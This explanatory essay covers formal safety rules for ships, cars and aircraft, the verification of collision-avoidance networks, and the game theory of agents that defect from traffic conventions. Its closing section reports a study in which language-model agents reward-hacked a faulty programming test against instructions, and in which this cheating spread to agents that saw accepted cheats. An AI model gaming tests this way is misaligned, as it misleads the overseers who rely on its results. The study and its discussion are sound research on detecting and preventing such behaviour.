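A computer can't check whether a ship took "early and substantial action" until someone has defined those words. Müller, Finkeldei and colleagues (2026), in *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning*, use a formula for a ship that has to give way to one other ship. The formula is in signal temporal logic, a language for stating what must be true and when. With simpler names and their numbers filled in, it reads:

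G ( persistent encounter ⇒ F[60 s, 135 s] turn ∧ F[60 s, 210 s] clear )

- **G** means "always". The part in brackets must hold throughout the simulated voyage, which lasts up to 20 minutes.
- **Persistent encounter** means that for 60 seconds, the other ship's position and heading have matched a type of encounter, such as a crossing, and the ships have been on course to come within 1.8 km of each other in the next seven minutes.
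- **⇒** means "implies". The ship has to do the rest only if there is a persistent encounter.
- **F[60 s, 135 s] turn** means that at some moment between 60 and 135 seconds after the encounter began, the ship has turned at least 20°. In a crossing or head-on encounter, the turn must be to starboard.
- **∧** means "and".
- **F[60 s, 210 s] clear** means that at some moment between 60 and 210 seconds, the ships are no longer on course to come too close.

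The collision regulations contain none of these numbers. Hanna Krasowski and Matthias Althoff, who developed the formula, chose them from knowledge of navigation. A ship can therefore fail this test without breaking the law. It violates the formula if it turns 19°, or if it gives way by slowing down, which the regulations allow.

The logic also measures how far a ship is from breaking the rule. For the turn, the margin is the number of degrees beyond 20° divided by the ship's fastest rate of turn, about 0.86° a second. A 25° turn has a margin of 5.8 seconds, and a 10° turn has a margin of −11.6 seconds. For two conditions joined by "and", the overall margin is the smaller of their margins. A computer can then search for encounters that minimize this margin.

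### A driving rule with a proof

Long test drives are weak evidence that a car is safe. If a car causes a fatal accident once in a million hours on average, there is a 37% chance that a million-hour test will include none. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes a target of one fatal accident per billion hours, which would take about 30 billion miles of driving to test. Any change to the planning software would require repeating the test.

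Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), defines careful driving mathematically, so that engineers can prove that a car's planning software drives carefully. It builds on five rules:

1. Don't hit a car from behind.
2. Don't cut in recklessly.
3. "Right-of-way is given, not taken."
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid an accident if you can do so without causing another.

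For the first rule, RSS defines the shortest safe distance between two cars travelling in the same direction:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *ρa*)²/(2*b*) − *v*ᶠ²/(2*B*)

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*ᶠ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates at *a* until it responds and then brakes at only *b*, while the front car brakes at *B* from the start. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero.

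Suppose both cars travel at 14 metres a second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, *a* is 3 m/s², *b* is 4 and *B* is 8. The rear car covers 7.4 metres before it responds and 30 metres while braking. The front car stops in 12.3 metres, so the safe distance is about 25 metres.

If the gap becomes too short, the rear car must brake at *b* or harder once its response time has passed, and keep braking until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. We can prove by induction that it never hits the front car. The rear car starts at a safe distance. When the gap shrinks to the minimum, the formula guarantees that braking will prevent a collision. If the car stops, it doesn't move again until the gap is safe, so the same argument applies the next time the gap shrinks to the minimum.

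A car surrounded by others can work out its duty to each one separately and obey the strictest limit on its acceleration. On roads where all lanes have the same shape, these duties never conflict, unlike those of the three ships, each of which had to both give way and hold course. But this depends on exactly how the duties are worded. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that if a front car also had to speed up when another approached quickly from behind, a car between two others might have to brake and accelerate at the same time.

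Under the right-of-way rule, having priority doesn't excuse hitting a car that failed to yield. If a westbound car enters the tunnel by mistake, the eastbound car must stop whenever it can do so without causing another accident. This makes the convention safer, but it doesn't get traffic moving again. The safety proof still holds if the two cars stay stopped nose to nose indefinitely.

### What the no-blame guarantee is worth

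Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is meant to guarantee that a car never causes an accident, but the car can still be in one. If it is surrounded by other cars, it can't escape when one of them swerves into it. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (2018) accepts this limit because a car can't avoid every situation in which others could hit it. The paper describes the guarantee as not causing a collision within the next one or two seconds. That is useful for assigning blame, but passengers can be hurt whoever is at fault.

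The guarantee also depends on the values assumed in the rule. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 9.8 metres, and the rear car can hit it at about 4.4 metres a second while following its own version of the rule. Assuming that the front car can brake harder is safer but slows traffic. In the extreme case, each car treats the one ahead as stationary, and the safe distance rises to 37 metres. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the values. Until they do, cars from two makers can both comply with RSS and still be incompatible.

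*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) objects that RSS states its rules as equations of motion instead of in formal logic, so nobody can derive their logical consequences. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) partly answers this objection with a machine-checked proof that cars following RSS don't collide. The proof covers only movement along the lane, not cutting in from the side.

### Proving that an aircraft's orders are safe

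ACAS X is a newer alternative to TCAS II, the system that orders one aircraft to climb and the other to descend. According to ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* (2022), simulations suggest ACAS X would reduce near mid-air collisions by about 20% compared with TCAS II Version 7.1, with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversed orders. It can coordinate with aircraft that still use TCAS, and international standards have allowed its use since November 2022.

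ACAS X chooses its orders from a table that its designers computed in advance. For each situation, the table scores every possible order, with a large penalty for a near-collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. In *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) report that the table has more than 29 million regions, so a direct proof would have to cover at least half a trillion cases.

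Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues avoided this by defining a safe region for each order, regardless of what the table recommends. A safe region is a set of positions and speeds from which the aircraft can't have a near-collision if the pilot obeys the order. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) gives the form of their theorem. In words, if the aircraft starts in the safe region and every new order is safe when ACAS X issues it, no sequence of orders and movements ends in a collision.

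As a simplified example of a safe region, suppose two aircraft are level at the same altitude and one is ordered to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. Its pilot takes five seconds to respond, then accelerates upwards at a quarter of a g, the minimum the FAA assumes. About 10.6 seconds after the order, the aircraft has gained 100 feet, enough to avoid a near-collision. At a closing speed of 900 knots, the order is safe only if it comes when the aircraft are at least 2.7 nautical miles apart.

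The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to calculate such regions automatically. The proof assumed that the other aircraft would fly straight at a constant speed. In the example, if the other aircraft began the same climb at the same time, the separation would stay at zero.

Cleaveland and colleagues removed this assumption by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots. Both want to avoid a collision, but they may choose manoeuvres that conflict. The researchers proved that under certain conditions, the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that prevents a near-collision, whatever the other does within set limits. One condition is that the other aircraft can't out-manoeuvre the first. The table still has to recommend the safe manoeuvre, and the pilot has to fly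 it.

### Checking neural networks

The drone version, ACAS Xu, issues instructions to turn left or right. Its table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so developers built a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks totalling less than 3 megabytes. The networks also produce outputs for situations between the table's entries, and some of those outputs could be wrong. Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of tests can cover a continuous range of inputs.

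*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a method for checking whether a neural network satisfies a given property for every input the property covers. The networks tested in the paper each have 300 units that either pass on a positive number unchanged or output zero. If the state of every unit is known, the network is a linear calculation, but there are 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states. Reluplex searches for an input that breaks the property. It lets units temporarily violate their rule, repairs them one by one, and considers a unit's two states separately only if repairs keep failing. Unless it runs out of time, it either finds an input that breaks the property or shows that none exists.

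The researchers checked ten properties. The table gives examples.

| Situation | Expected behaviour | Networks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder far away and much slower | "Clear of conflict" scores better than a set threshold | 45 | Proved for 41, timed out for 4 |
| Similar conditions | "Clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
| Intruder directly ahead | Never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all |
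| Intruder near, approaching from the left | "Strong right" | 1 | Proved |
| Large vertical separation | Never a strong turn | 1 | Timed out |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left" | "Clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False |

The researchers judged the 35 failures acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous order. The last failure was a real discrepancy with the original table, and they planned to correct it by retraining the network. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used to process images.

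Reluplex uses rounded arithmetic for speed, so even its "proved" results aren't fully guaranteed. More importantly, none of the ten properties covers whether a drone that follows its orders will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggest combining their method with Jeannin's safe regions to show that it will. The properties also concern one drone's orders at a time, so they don't show that two drones would choose compatible turns.

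### Searching for violations during training

When a proof is out of reach, engineers can search for encounters in which an agent breaks the rule, a method called falsification. Müller and colleagues made this search part of training for a simulated ship:

1. In each round of training, the software sets up 16 encounters with another ship.
2. An optimiser adjusts the other ship's movements, trying up to 320 versions of each encounter, to lower the trained ship's margin on the give-way formula. The other ship must obey its own rules, so that any violation is the trained ship's fault.
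3. The encounters go into a pool of 1,024, where they replace the oldest ones.
4. The trained ship practises on encounters drawn at random from the pool.

Because the formula uses "implies", a ship passes automatically if no encounter occurs. The optimiser therefore steers the ships into an encounter before searching for a violation. Automatic passes can also inflate pass rates in testing. A ship with standard training passed 95.7% of random tests, but only 78.3% of those in which it had to give way.

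The researchers compared standard training with three versions of their method, each using a different optimiser. They trained every version ten times and tested it in 10,000 random scenarios and 10,000 adversarial ones.

| Scenarios | Measure | Standard training | With falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Had to give way | 21% | 33–38% |
| Random | Obeyed when it had to give way | 78% | 89–90% |
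| Random | Reached its destination | 75% | 44–47% |
| Adversarial | Obeyed when it had to give way | 36% | 72–73% |

The adversarial comparison is biased towards the new method, because the scenarios came from the pools used to train that method. The random scenarios are a fairer test, and they show a smaller but clear improvement. The ships that gave way more reliably were also much less likely to reach their destinations, and they still broke the rule in about one in ten of the random encounters where it applied. For real use, Müller and colleagues suggest adding a provably safe fallback that takes over when the trained program proposes an illegal action.

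### When two compliant agents disagree

Being able to give way correctly doesn't help if neither ship thinks it has to. At sea, the boundary between crossing and overtaking is 112.5° from the bow of the ship ahead. Suppose ship Y approaches ship X from the right, almost exactly on this line. X measures the angle as 113°, concludes that Y is overtaking and holds its course. Y calculates 112°, concludes that they are crossing and also holds its course, because X is on its left. Each ship obeys the regulations according to its own readings until the danger is obvious.

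Under the regulations, an officer who is in doubt must assume that their ship is overtaking, but software needs a numerical threshold for doubt. If each ship's estimate can be off by 1°, X might hold its course when Y's estimate is as low as 110.5°, so Y should give way whenever its estimate is above that. Sometimes both ships will then give way, which is usually better than both holding course, although their turns could still conflict.

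Testers can use cross-play to look for such disagreements before the agents meet in traffic. They put two makers' programs in the same simulated encounter, give each realistic sensor errors, and compare the roles that the programs choose. Most of the tests should be close to a boundary, where mismatches are most likely. Testers could also use falsification, adjusting the ships' positions until the programs disagree. A measure like the convention gap could show whether agents from one maker rely on private signals that another maker's agents would miss.

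The number of tests needed grows quickly as the acceptable mismatch rate falls and the number of makers rises. If 300 randomly chosen encounters produce no mismatch, testers can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below one in a million takes about 3 million encounters without a mismatch. Ten makers form 45 pairs, and each time one of them updates its software, nine pairs need testing again. A shared set of encounters with agreed answers would require fewer tests, because each maker could test against that set instead of against every other maker, but it would only cover the situations its authors thought to include.

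Logs of real encounters can show mismatches that simulations miss. To be useful, they need to record what each agent perceived, which role it chose and when, using synchronised clocks. One company's log may show that another car failed to yield, but investigators need both cars' logs to tell whether that car missed the sign, misjudged who arrived first or ignored the rule. Near misses and brief standoffs are especially worth collecting, because the same kind of disagreement could later lead both cars to go at once.

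### Deriving plans from ranked laws

Even when all the ships agree on the facts, their duties may conflict. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this by ranking legal duties. Its guideline for ships puts avoiding collisions first. The duties to give way and to hold course come below that, and neither outranks the other, because the regulations don't rank them. "Posetal" comes from "partially ordered set", the mathematical term for a ranking that leaves some items uncompared.

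A ship prefers plan B to plan A if, for every duty that B fulfils less well, there is a higher-ranked duty that B fulfils better. If B gives way better than A but holds course worse, the law doesn't favour either plan. Each ship can add private aims, such as a short route, but must rank them below its legal duties.

The software then looks for Nash equilibria among the ships' plans. The researchers proved that adding private aims can remove equilibria but never create new ones, so a ship's own interests can't make an illegal set of plans acceptable. In an encounter like the one where three ships each had to give way and hold course, private aims reduced the number of legal equilibria from 102 to 17. A public score with a fixed tie-break then selects one of the remaining equilibria.

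In the selected plan, all three ships turned to starboard and violated their duty to hold course. An audit then checked whether each ship could have avoided the violation. Each had two alternative paths that would have met this duty, but either one would have made it worse at giving way, so the audit classed the violations as forced. In seven encounters with two to four ships, the selected plans produced no collisions, and every violation was forced.

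The same kind of check can identify a ship that breaks the law unnecessarily, even when its private aims are unknown. In four test cases, one ship went straight to its destination at full speed regardless of its duties. The check identified that ship in three cases. In the fourth, the ship's duty was to hold its course, so it had done nothing illegal.

This system also combines a convention with negotiation, because the ships exchange proposed plans within legal limits. In the three-ship encounter, one method took 159 messages and always found the plan with the best public score. Another took about 11 but could produce a worse plan. At 0.2 seconds per message, 159 messages sent one after another would take 32 seconds. Ships can often wait that long, but cars at the tunnel can't.

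The system isn't ready for real ships. Each ship must commit to a complete path before the encounter begins, chosen from a limited list (41 paths per ship in the three-ship case). The largest test had 164,934 combinations of paths, which is too many to check in real time. A violation that looks forced in the audit might also be avoidable on a path that wasn't on the list.

### Vague terms and unfamiliar partners

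A proof about a formula applies to the law only as far as the formula matches the law. Researchers can replace "substantial" with 20°, but a court may decide that 20° was too little in a particular encounter. The precautions that "the ordinary practice of seamen" may require are even harder to write as a formula, because nobody has listed them all. Ranking duties lets regulators leave some priorities open instead of inventing them, but someone still has to define when a ship has fulfilled each duty.

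Proofs and tests also depend on how the other agent behaves. In Müller and colleagues' training, the other ship always obeyed its rules, so the results don't show how the trained ship would respond to one that didn't. A realistic simulator only partly solves this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a simulator can predict one driving program's accident rate accurately and still be wrong about another's. If the second program occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may not model their reaction.

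Agents can still check some of these assumptions during an encounter. *Slow Down, Move Over* derives monitors from its formal model and uses them in simulation to detect behaviour that the model doesn't allow. A similar monitor in a car could detect that the car ahead was braking at 10 m/s², above the maximum of 8 assumed in the proof. In the earlier example, the rear car would have avoided the collision by braking at 4.4 m/s² instead of 4.

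## How to keep a convention working when some agents defect

A car's monitor can detect that another car has entered the tunnel out of turn, but not why. The other car may have a fault, follow a different convention or be cheating for gain. These defectors need different remedies, and their behaviour over many encounters helps to tell them apart. If the rule is "eastbound first", they would typically act as follows:

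| Defector | When westbound | When eastbound | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty car | Usually waits, sometimes goes | Usually goes, sometimes waits | Repair |
| Car with the opposite rule | Goes | Waits | A shared rule and an update |
| Cheat | Goes if the other car will brake | Goes | Remove the gain from cheating |

A cheating car could go out of turn only occasionally so that it looks faulty. But a faulty compass should cause errors that hurt the car as well as errors that help it. If each error is equally likely to do either, the chance that ten in a row help the car is 1 in 1,024.

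A remedy can fail if it doesn't address the reason an agent defects. A fine may persuade an owner to repair a compass, but it won't help a maker that doesn't know its rule differs from everyone else's. Publishing the rule more widely won't stop an agent that cheats, because it already knows the rule.

During the encounter, the other car has no time to work out which kind of defector it has met, so it has to brake for every kind.

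### How caution rewards cheating

Suppose a westbound car enters the tunnel when it should wait, and the eastbound car brakes. The westbound car gets 4 points instead of the 3 it would get by waiting, and the eastbound car gets 3 instead of 4. If the eastbound car didn't brake, both would get −20. Braking is right, and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety requires it, but it also rewards the westbound car for breaking the convention.

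Cheating is worthwhile only if the partner is almost certain to brake. If the partner brakes with probability *b*, the cheat's average payoff is 4*b* − 20(1 − *b*). To exceed the 3 points the cheat would get by waiting, *b* must be above 23/24, or about 96%. An honest car could remove the gain by refusing to brake for just over 4% of cheats. If a crash has a payoff of −200, it would need to refuse only about once in 200 times. But this would mean programming cars to crash deliberately, and some of the victims would be in cars that had entered the tunnel because of a fault.

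Cheats also do badly when they meet each other. Suppose a fraction *x* of cars always go, while the rest follow the rule and brake for cheats. The average payoffs are:

- honest car: 3.5(1 − *x*) + 3*x* = 3.5 − 0.5*x*
- cheat: 4(1 − *x*) − 20*x* = 4 − 24*x*

If owners copy whichever behaviour earns more, cheats will spread until they make up about 2.1% of cars, and two of them will crash in about one encounter in 2,200. If cheats can also brake in time, two that meet get 1 point each instead of crashing. A cheat then averages 4 − 3*x* points, and cheats spread until they make up 20% of cars. Braking in time prevents the crashes but makes cheating more common, and 4% of encounters end in a standoff.

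### Do people exploit cautious cars?

*Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016), an early model of this problem, treated a crosswalk as a game of Chicken. Pedestrians usually yield to human drivers, even when they have the right of way, because the driver may be drunk or distracted. Self-driving cars reliably stop, so pedestrians in the model crossed in front of them but yielded to human drivers, according to UC Santa Cruz's *driving change*. Millard-Ball predicted that self-driving cars would travel slowly in dense cities, and that they might also cut in front of one another because each could count on the other to brake.

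Drivers seem to take smaller gaps around automated cars. Soni, Reddy and colleagues (2022), in *Behavioral adaptations of human drivers interacting with automated vehicles*, tested 18 drivers on a road in the Netherlands. The same professional driver drove the test car throughout, but in some runs it had a fake sensor on the roof and a "Self-driving" sticker. Participants lowered a hand at the last moment they thought it was safe to pull out in front of the approaching car. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car appeared to be automated. One group's average gap fell from 8.82 to 7.59 seconds after they heard positive information about the car.

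However, participants didn't follow the apparently automated car any more closely. Soni and colleagues suggest that people take more risks when the other car is behind them and has to keep its distance. This fits the idea that people rely on the other car's caution, although lowering a hand is much safer than pulling out.

Evidence from real traffic is similar. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) compared 706 cases of drivers cutting in front of a Waymo with 3,172 cases of drivers cutting in front of other cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres for Waymos and 9.57 metres for other cars. A similar difference remained among cars travelling at similar speeds.

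This doesn't prove that the drivers were exploiting the Waymo. The Waymo tends to leave more space ahead, which gives drivers more chances to cut in. The cars cutting in were also typically 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo, so many of the gaps would have been growing. Gaps under 5 metres were less common in front of the Waymo, at 9.1% compared with 14.4%.

The evidence on pedestrians is less consistent. Hulse (2022), in *Pedestrians’ perceived vulnerability and observed behaviours relating to crossing and passing interactions*, surveyed 267 people and observed 330 encounters with driverless shuttle pods in a shared space in London. Survey respondents didn't consider pedestrians less vulnerable around driverless vehicles, and pedestrians near the pods took no undue risks. A review table in *Wait or cross?* (2026) includes an Australian survey in which people were more willing to cross in front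 of automated vehicles, and a virtual-reality experiment in France in which participants hesitated to do so. Some of the hesitation may come from unfamiliarity and could fade as people get used to the vehicles.

The clearest case of people exploiting a safety measure comes from an experiment with a real automated vehicle. In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) asked 27 people to cross the vehicle's path 20 times each, with a passenger on board who could cut the power at any moment. The passenger made three emergency stops. The pedestrians involved all said they had been deliberately testing the passenger and would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Three stops in 540 crossings is few, but the pedestrians' explanation closely matches the theory.

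### More assertive cars

Automated cars can be very cautious. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), an automated vehicle kept waiting for several seconds after a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user had left its path in 140 of 150 test cases. Passengers interviewed for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026) complained that cautious driving let other vehicles cut in. According to InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos. It’s Not Just Her*, one driver in Austin boasted of taking Waymos' turns at stop signs because she knew they would stop.

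Waymo has responded by making its cars "confidently assertive". Its product manager Chris Ludwick says in *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) that passive cars disrupt traffic and that Waymo needed the change to expand in San Francisco. The change makes other drivers less certain that a Waymo will give way.

But an assertive car may also fail to yield to people who have priority. One pedestrian recorded more than a dozen Waymos failing to stop at a crosswalk in one week, according to Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*. Waymo said its software predicts whether a pedestrian will cross. A pedestrian may therefore have to step out boldly to keep priority, because the car may not stop for someone who waits to see what it will do.

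Waymo also has a good safety record to protect. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports an insurance industry study which found that Waymos had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in four cities. The comparison doesn't show how much of this comes from caution, so Waymo can't use it to determine how much more assertive its cars can safely be.

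### When future losses deter a cheat

An agent may decide not to cheat if it would lose more in later encounters than it gains now. Suppose the other car detects cheating with probability *d*. After a detection, the two cars abandon the rule and choose at random in every later encounter, as in the mixed equilibrium. The cheating car then averages 1.23 points per encounter instead of 3.5, a loss of 2.27.

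Let *δ* be the weight the cheat gives to the next encounter relative to the present one. This includes the chance that the next encounter happens at all. The encounter after that has a weight of *δ*², and so on, so all later encounters together have a weight of *δ* + *δ*² + *δ*³ + … = *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cheating once gains 1 point, so the expected future loss deters it if:

*d* × *δ*/(1 − *δ*) × 2.27 ≥ 1

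| Chance of detection (*d*) | Smallest *δ* that deters cheating | Equivalent number of later encounters |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| 50% | 0.47 | 0.88 |
| 10% | 0.82 | 4.4 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 44 |

The calculation assumes that the cheat will meet the same car again, or other cars that know what it did. Suppose there are 1,000 other cars and each remembers only its own encounters. Even if the victim always detects the cheating, the cheat will meet that car again only about once in 1,000 encounters. It would take about 440 further encounters for the expected loss to reach 1 point. If all the cars share records, one further encounter is more than enough.

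Shared records need reliable identities. If an agent that cheats can get a new identity after each offence, *δ* is effectively zero. Records may also work better if they identify the maker as well as the car. The maker usually controls the software, and its fleet may pass through the tunnel every day even if a single robotaxi rarely does.

Permanent punishment is too harsh if detection is unreliable. If an honest car has a 1% chance of looking like a cheat in each encounter, its cooperation with a partner would last only about 100 encounters. Punishing each detected offence for five encounters would still deter a cheat that has a 10% chance of being caught, if *δ* is close to 1. Honest cars would then lose only about 0.11 points per encounter to false alarms.

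Punishment by random choice also hurts the punisher, who loses the same 2.27 points and faces a 1.3% risk of a crash. Both cars would gain by agreeing to end the punishment, though neither would gain by abandoning it alone. A cheat that expects to be forgiven has less reason to follow the convention. Fines avoid this problem because they don't require honest cars to give up a safe rule.

### Making false signals unprofitable

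Some defectors follow the rule but lie about the facts. If cars carrying patients go first, a westbound car can gain a point by falsely claiming to have one. If one car in ten has a patient and half of the others pretend to, only 18% of claims are true. If every car claims to have a patient, the claims carry no information, and the rule does no better than one that ignores patients.

A car's position and direction are much harder to fake than a claim in a message, because the other car can measure them with its own sensors. If low serial numbers go first, a cheat can try to claim a low one, so an independent authority would have to certify the numbers. A cheat could also claim priority for an ill passenger, and a digital signature on its message wouldn't prove that the passenger is ill.

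Claims of urgency can still be useful if false ones cost enough. A westbound car gains 7 points by going first if it carries a patient and only 1 if it doesn't, so a fee of between 1 and 7 points would be worth paying only for cars with patients. A fee of 2 points, paid to the car that gives way, would more than cover that car's loss of 1 point. But a fee measures willingness to pay, so a rich passenger who is late for a flight might pay it too.

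Random checks are fairer because real patients are not fined. If inspectors check 5% of claims, a fine of more than 20 points makes a false claim unprofitable on average. Someone still has to define a genuine emergency and inspect the evidence.

### Fining the violation as well as the crash

Making cheating cars compensate honest ones for crashes does little to deter cheating when honest cars nearly always brake, because a cheat owes nothing unless there is a crash. If a cheat must give the honest car the 24 points it loses in a crash, cheating is still worthwhile when the honest car is more than 98% likely to brake. Without compensation, the threshold is 96%.

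Cars should therefore be penalized for entering out of turn, even if nobody is hurt. With a 10% chance of detection, a fine of more than 10 points removes the gain. The fine works even if the cheat never meets the same car again, but an authority has to identify the cheat's owner and prove the violation. Logs from both cars would help, since a cheat could alter its own.

Traffic law has been slow to adapt to cars without drivers. Police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo in September 2025 after seeing it make an illegal U-turn. Bindley reported that officers couldn't ticket a driverless car at the time, although the law was about to change. Waymo apologised and said it would look into the incident. Such complaints may influence a carmaker that values its reputation, but they may not deter one that gains from aggressive driving.

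### A safe fallback without a reward

Soni and Fox's vehicle used a different kind of deterrent. In their model, Sequential Chicken, the pedestrian and the vehicle repeatedly choose to move fast or slowly as they approach each other. The software works backwards from the possible outcomes to calculate how likely each party should be to slow down at every distance. This likelihood rises as they get closer, but the vehicle always keeps a small chance of not yielding, so the pedestrian can't be sure it will.

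Pedestrians won 57% of the conflicts. The model fitted their choices best when it assumed they saw a clash as no worse than losing three seconds. They probably saw it that way because the vehicle moved at no more than 0.2 metres a second and a passenger could stop it. Soni and Fox suggest that a vehicle could deter people by coming uncomfortably close instead of risking a collision. At normal road speeds, though, a small error could injure someone.

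At the tunnel, the honest car could instead stop safely and refuse to back up. Both cars get 1 point if it refuses, and the cheat gets 4 if it doesn't. If the honest car refuses with probability *h*, the cheat averages 4 − 3*h* points, so refusing one time in three removes the gain from cheating without risking a crash. But each refusal loses the honest car 2 points, and the two cars may block everyone behind them.

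Where records and fines exist, it is better for a car to brake, let the defecting car through and report it. The car that yields loses a point, but it doesn't have to work out in a few seconds why the other car broke the convention. Investigators can later fine a cheat, order repairs or correct a mismatch between two makers' rules. Without effective enforcement, cars may occasionally need to refuse to yield, but only where a blocked road does little harm.

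### What keeps language models cooperating

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, compared several ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. Six language models played four games in which individual incentives lead to a worse result for everyone. An example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player always earns more by acting selfishly, but both earn more if neither does. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points. They then added one of four mechanisms:

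- **Repetition.** The same players met again, with an 80% chance of another round after each one.
- **Reputation.** Players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's recent record. A fuller version also included the records of that partner's past partners.
- **Mediation.** Players could let a mediator act for them. Its public plan depended on who else had done the same.
- **Contracts.** Players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

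For mediation and contracts, the models proposed terms and voted on them. The table shows average scores, where 0 is the result if everyone acts selfishly and 1 if everyone cooperates. The last column shows results from a simulated population in which higher-earning models became more common.

| Mechanism | Equal mix of models | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
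| Reputation, recent record | 0.32 | Not tested |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | Not tested |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation through the same kind of threat as in the deterrence condition. But universal selfishness is still an equilibrium, so the models have to find the better one. Records helped less than the theory might suggest. The models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no history. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts make the new incentives explicit, while models have to interpret a record. The experiment included only one or two versions of each mechanism, so a simpler record or a shared standard for judging it might work better.

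The tunnel is an easier problem than the prisoner's dilemma, because cheating benefits a car only if the other car gives way. The researchers also tried a coordination game called the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but either can settle for less by hunting alone. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to choose the stag. Every mechanism except contracts solved this problem for GPT-4o and the small Qwen model, possibly because contracts made the game more complicated.

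Two cars approaching the tunnel have no time to propose and vote on a contract. Their makers could agree in advance, as part of the convention, that a car which goes out of turn pays the other a fixed sum. Someone would still have to collect the money, whereas in the experiment every payment went through automatically.

### How cheating spreads

One successful cheat can influence other agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave language-model agents programming tasks with one wrong test that correct code would always fail. Vaid told them not to write code specially to pass that test, and to report the problem if they couldn't complete the task properly.

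When working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, agents could see their teammates' submitted code and whether the system had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of these experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases, even when it could see an accepted cheat.

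Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the work of six neighbours. One planted agent always cheated, and none of the work carried a label. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, but to only 12% when planted honest agents posted warnings. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule, so the cheating didn't always last.

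Catching a cheat didn't undo its influence. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them also cheated. When the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Warnings worked better when they came early: 20% of agents cheated after a warning about a cheat with no label, compared with 82% if the system had already accepted the cheat.

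These rates don't predict how cars would behave at a tunnel. In Vaid's experiments, a cheat showed other agents how to pass a test that honest code couldn't pass, whereas every car can already enter a tunnel out of turn, and an honest car still gets through. A car also gains less from cheating at the tunnel as cheating spreads, because cheats meet one another more often. A committed minority can overturn a naming convention by giving other agents a reason to match it, but a car that matches a cheat by also going will crash.

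The effect of acceptance is more relevant, because agents may learn from records that reward cheating. Suppose a fleet's software learns from its own trips and scores them by travel time and collisions. A car that enters out of turn and makes another car brake will score well, and the next update may teach the whole fleet to do the same. The maker should check who had priority before counting a trip as a success. Vaid similarly recommends that systems accept code only after it passes hidden tests.
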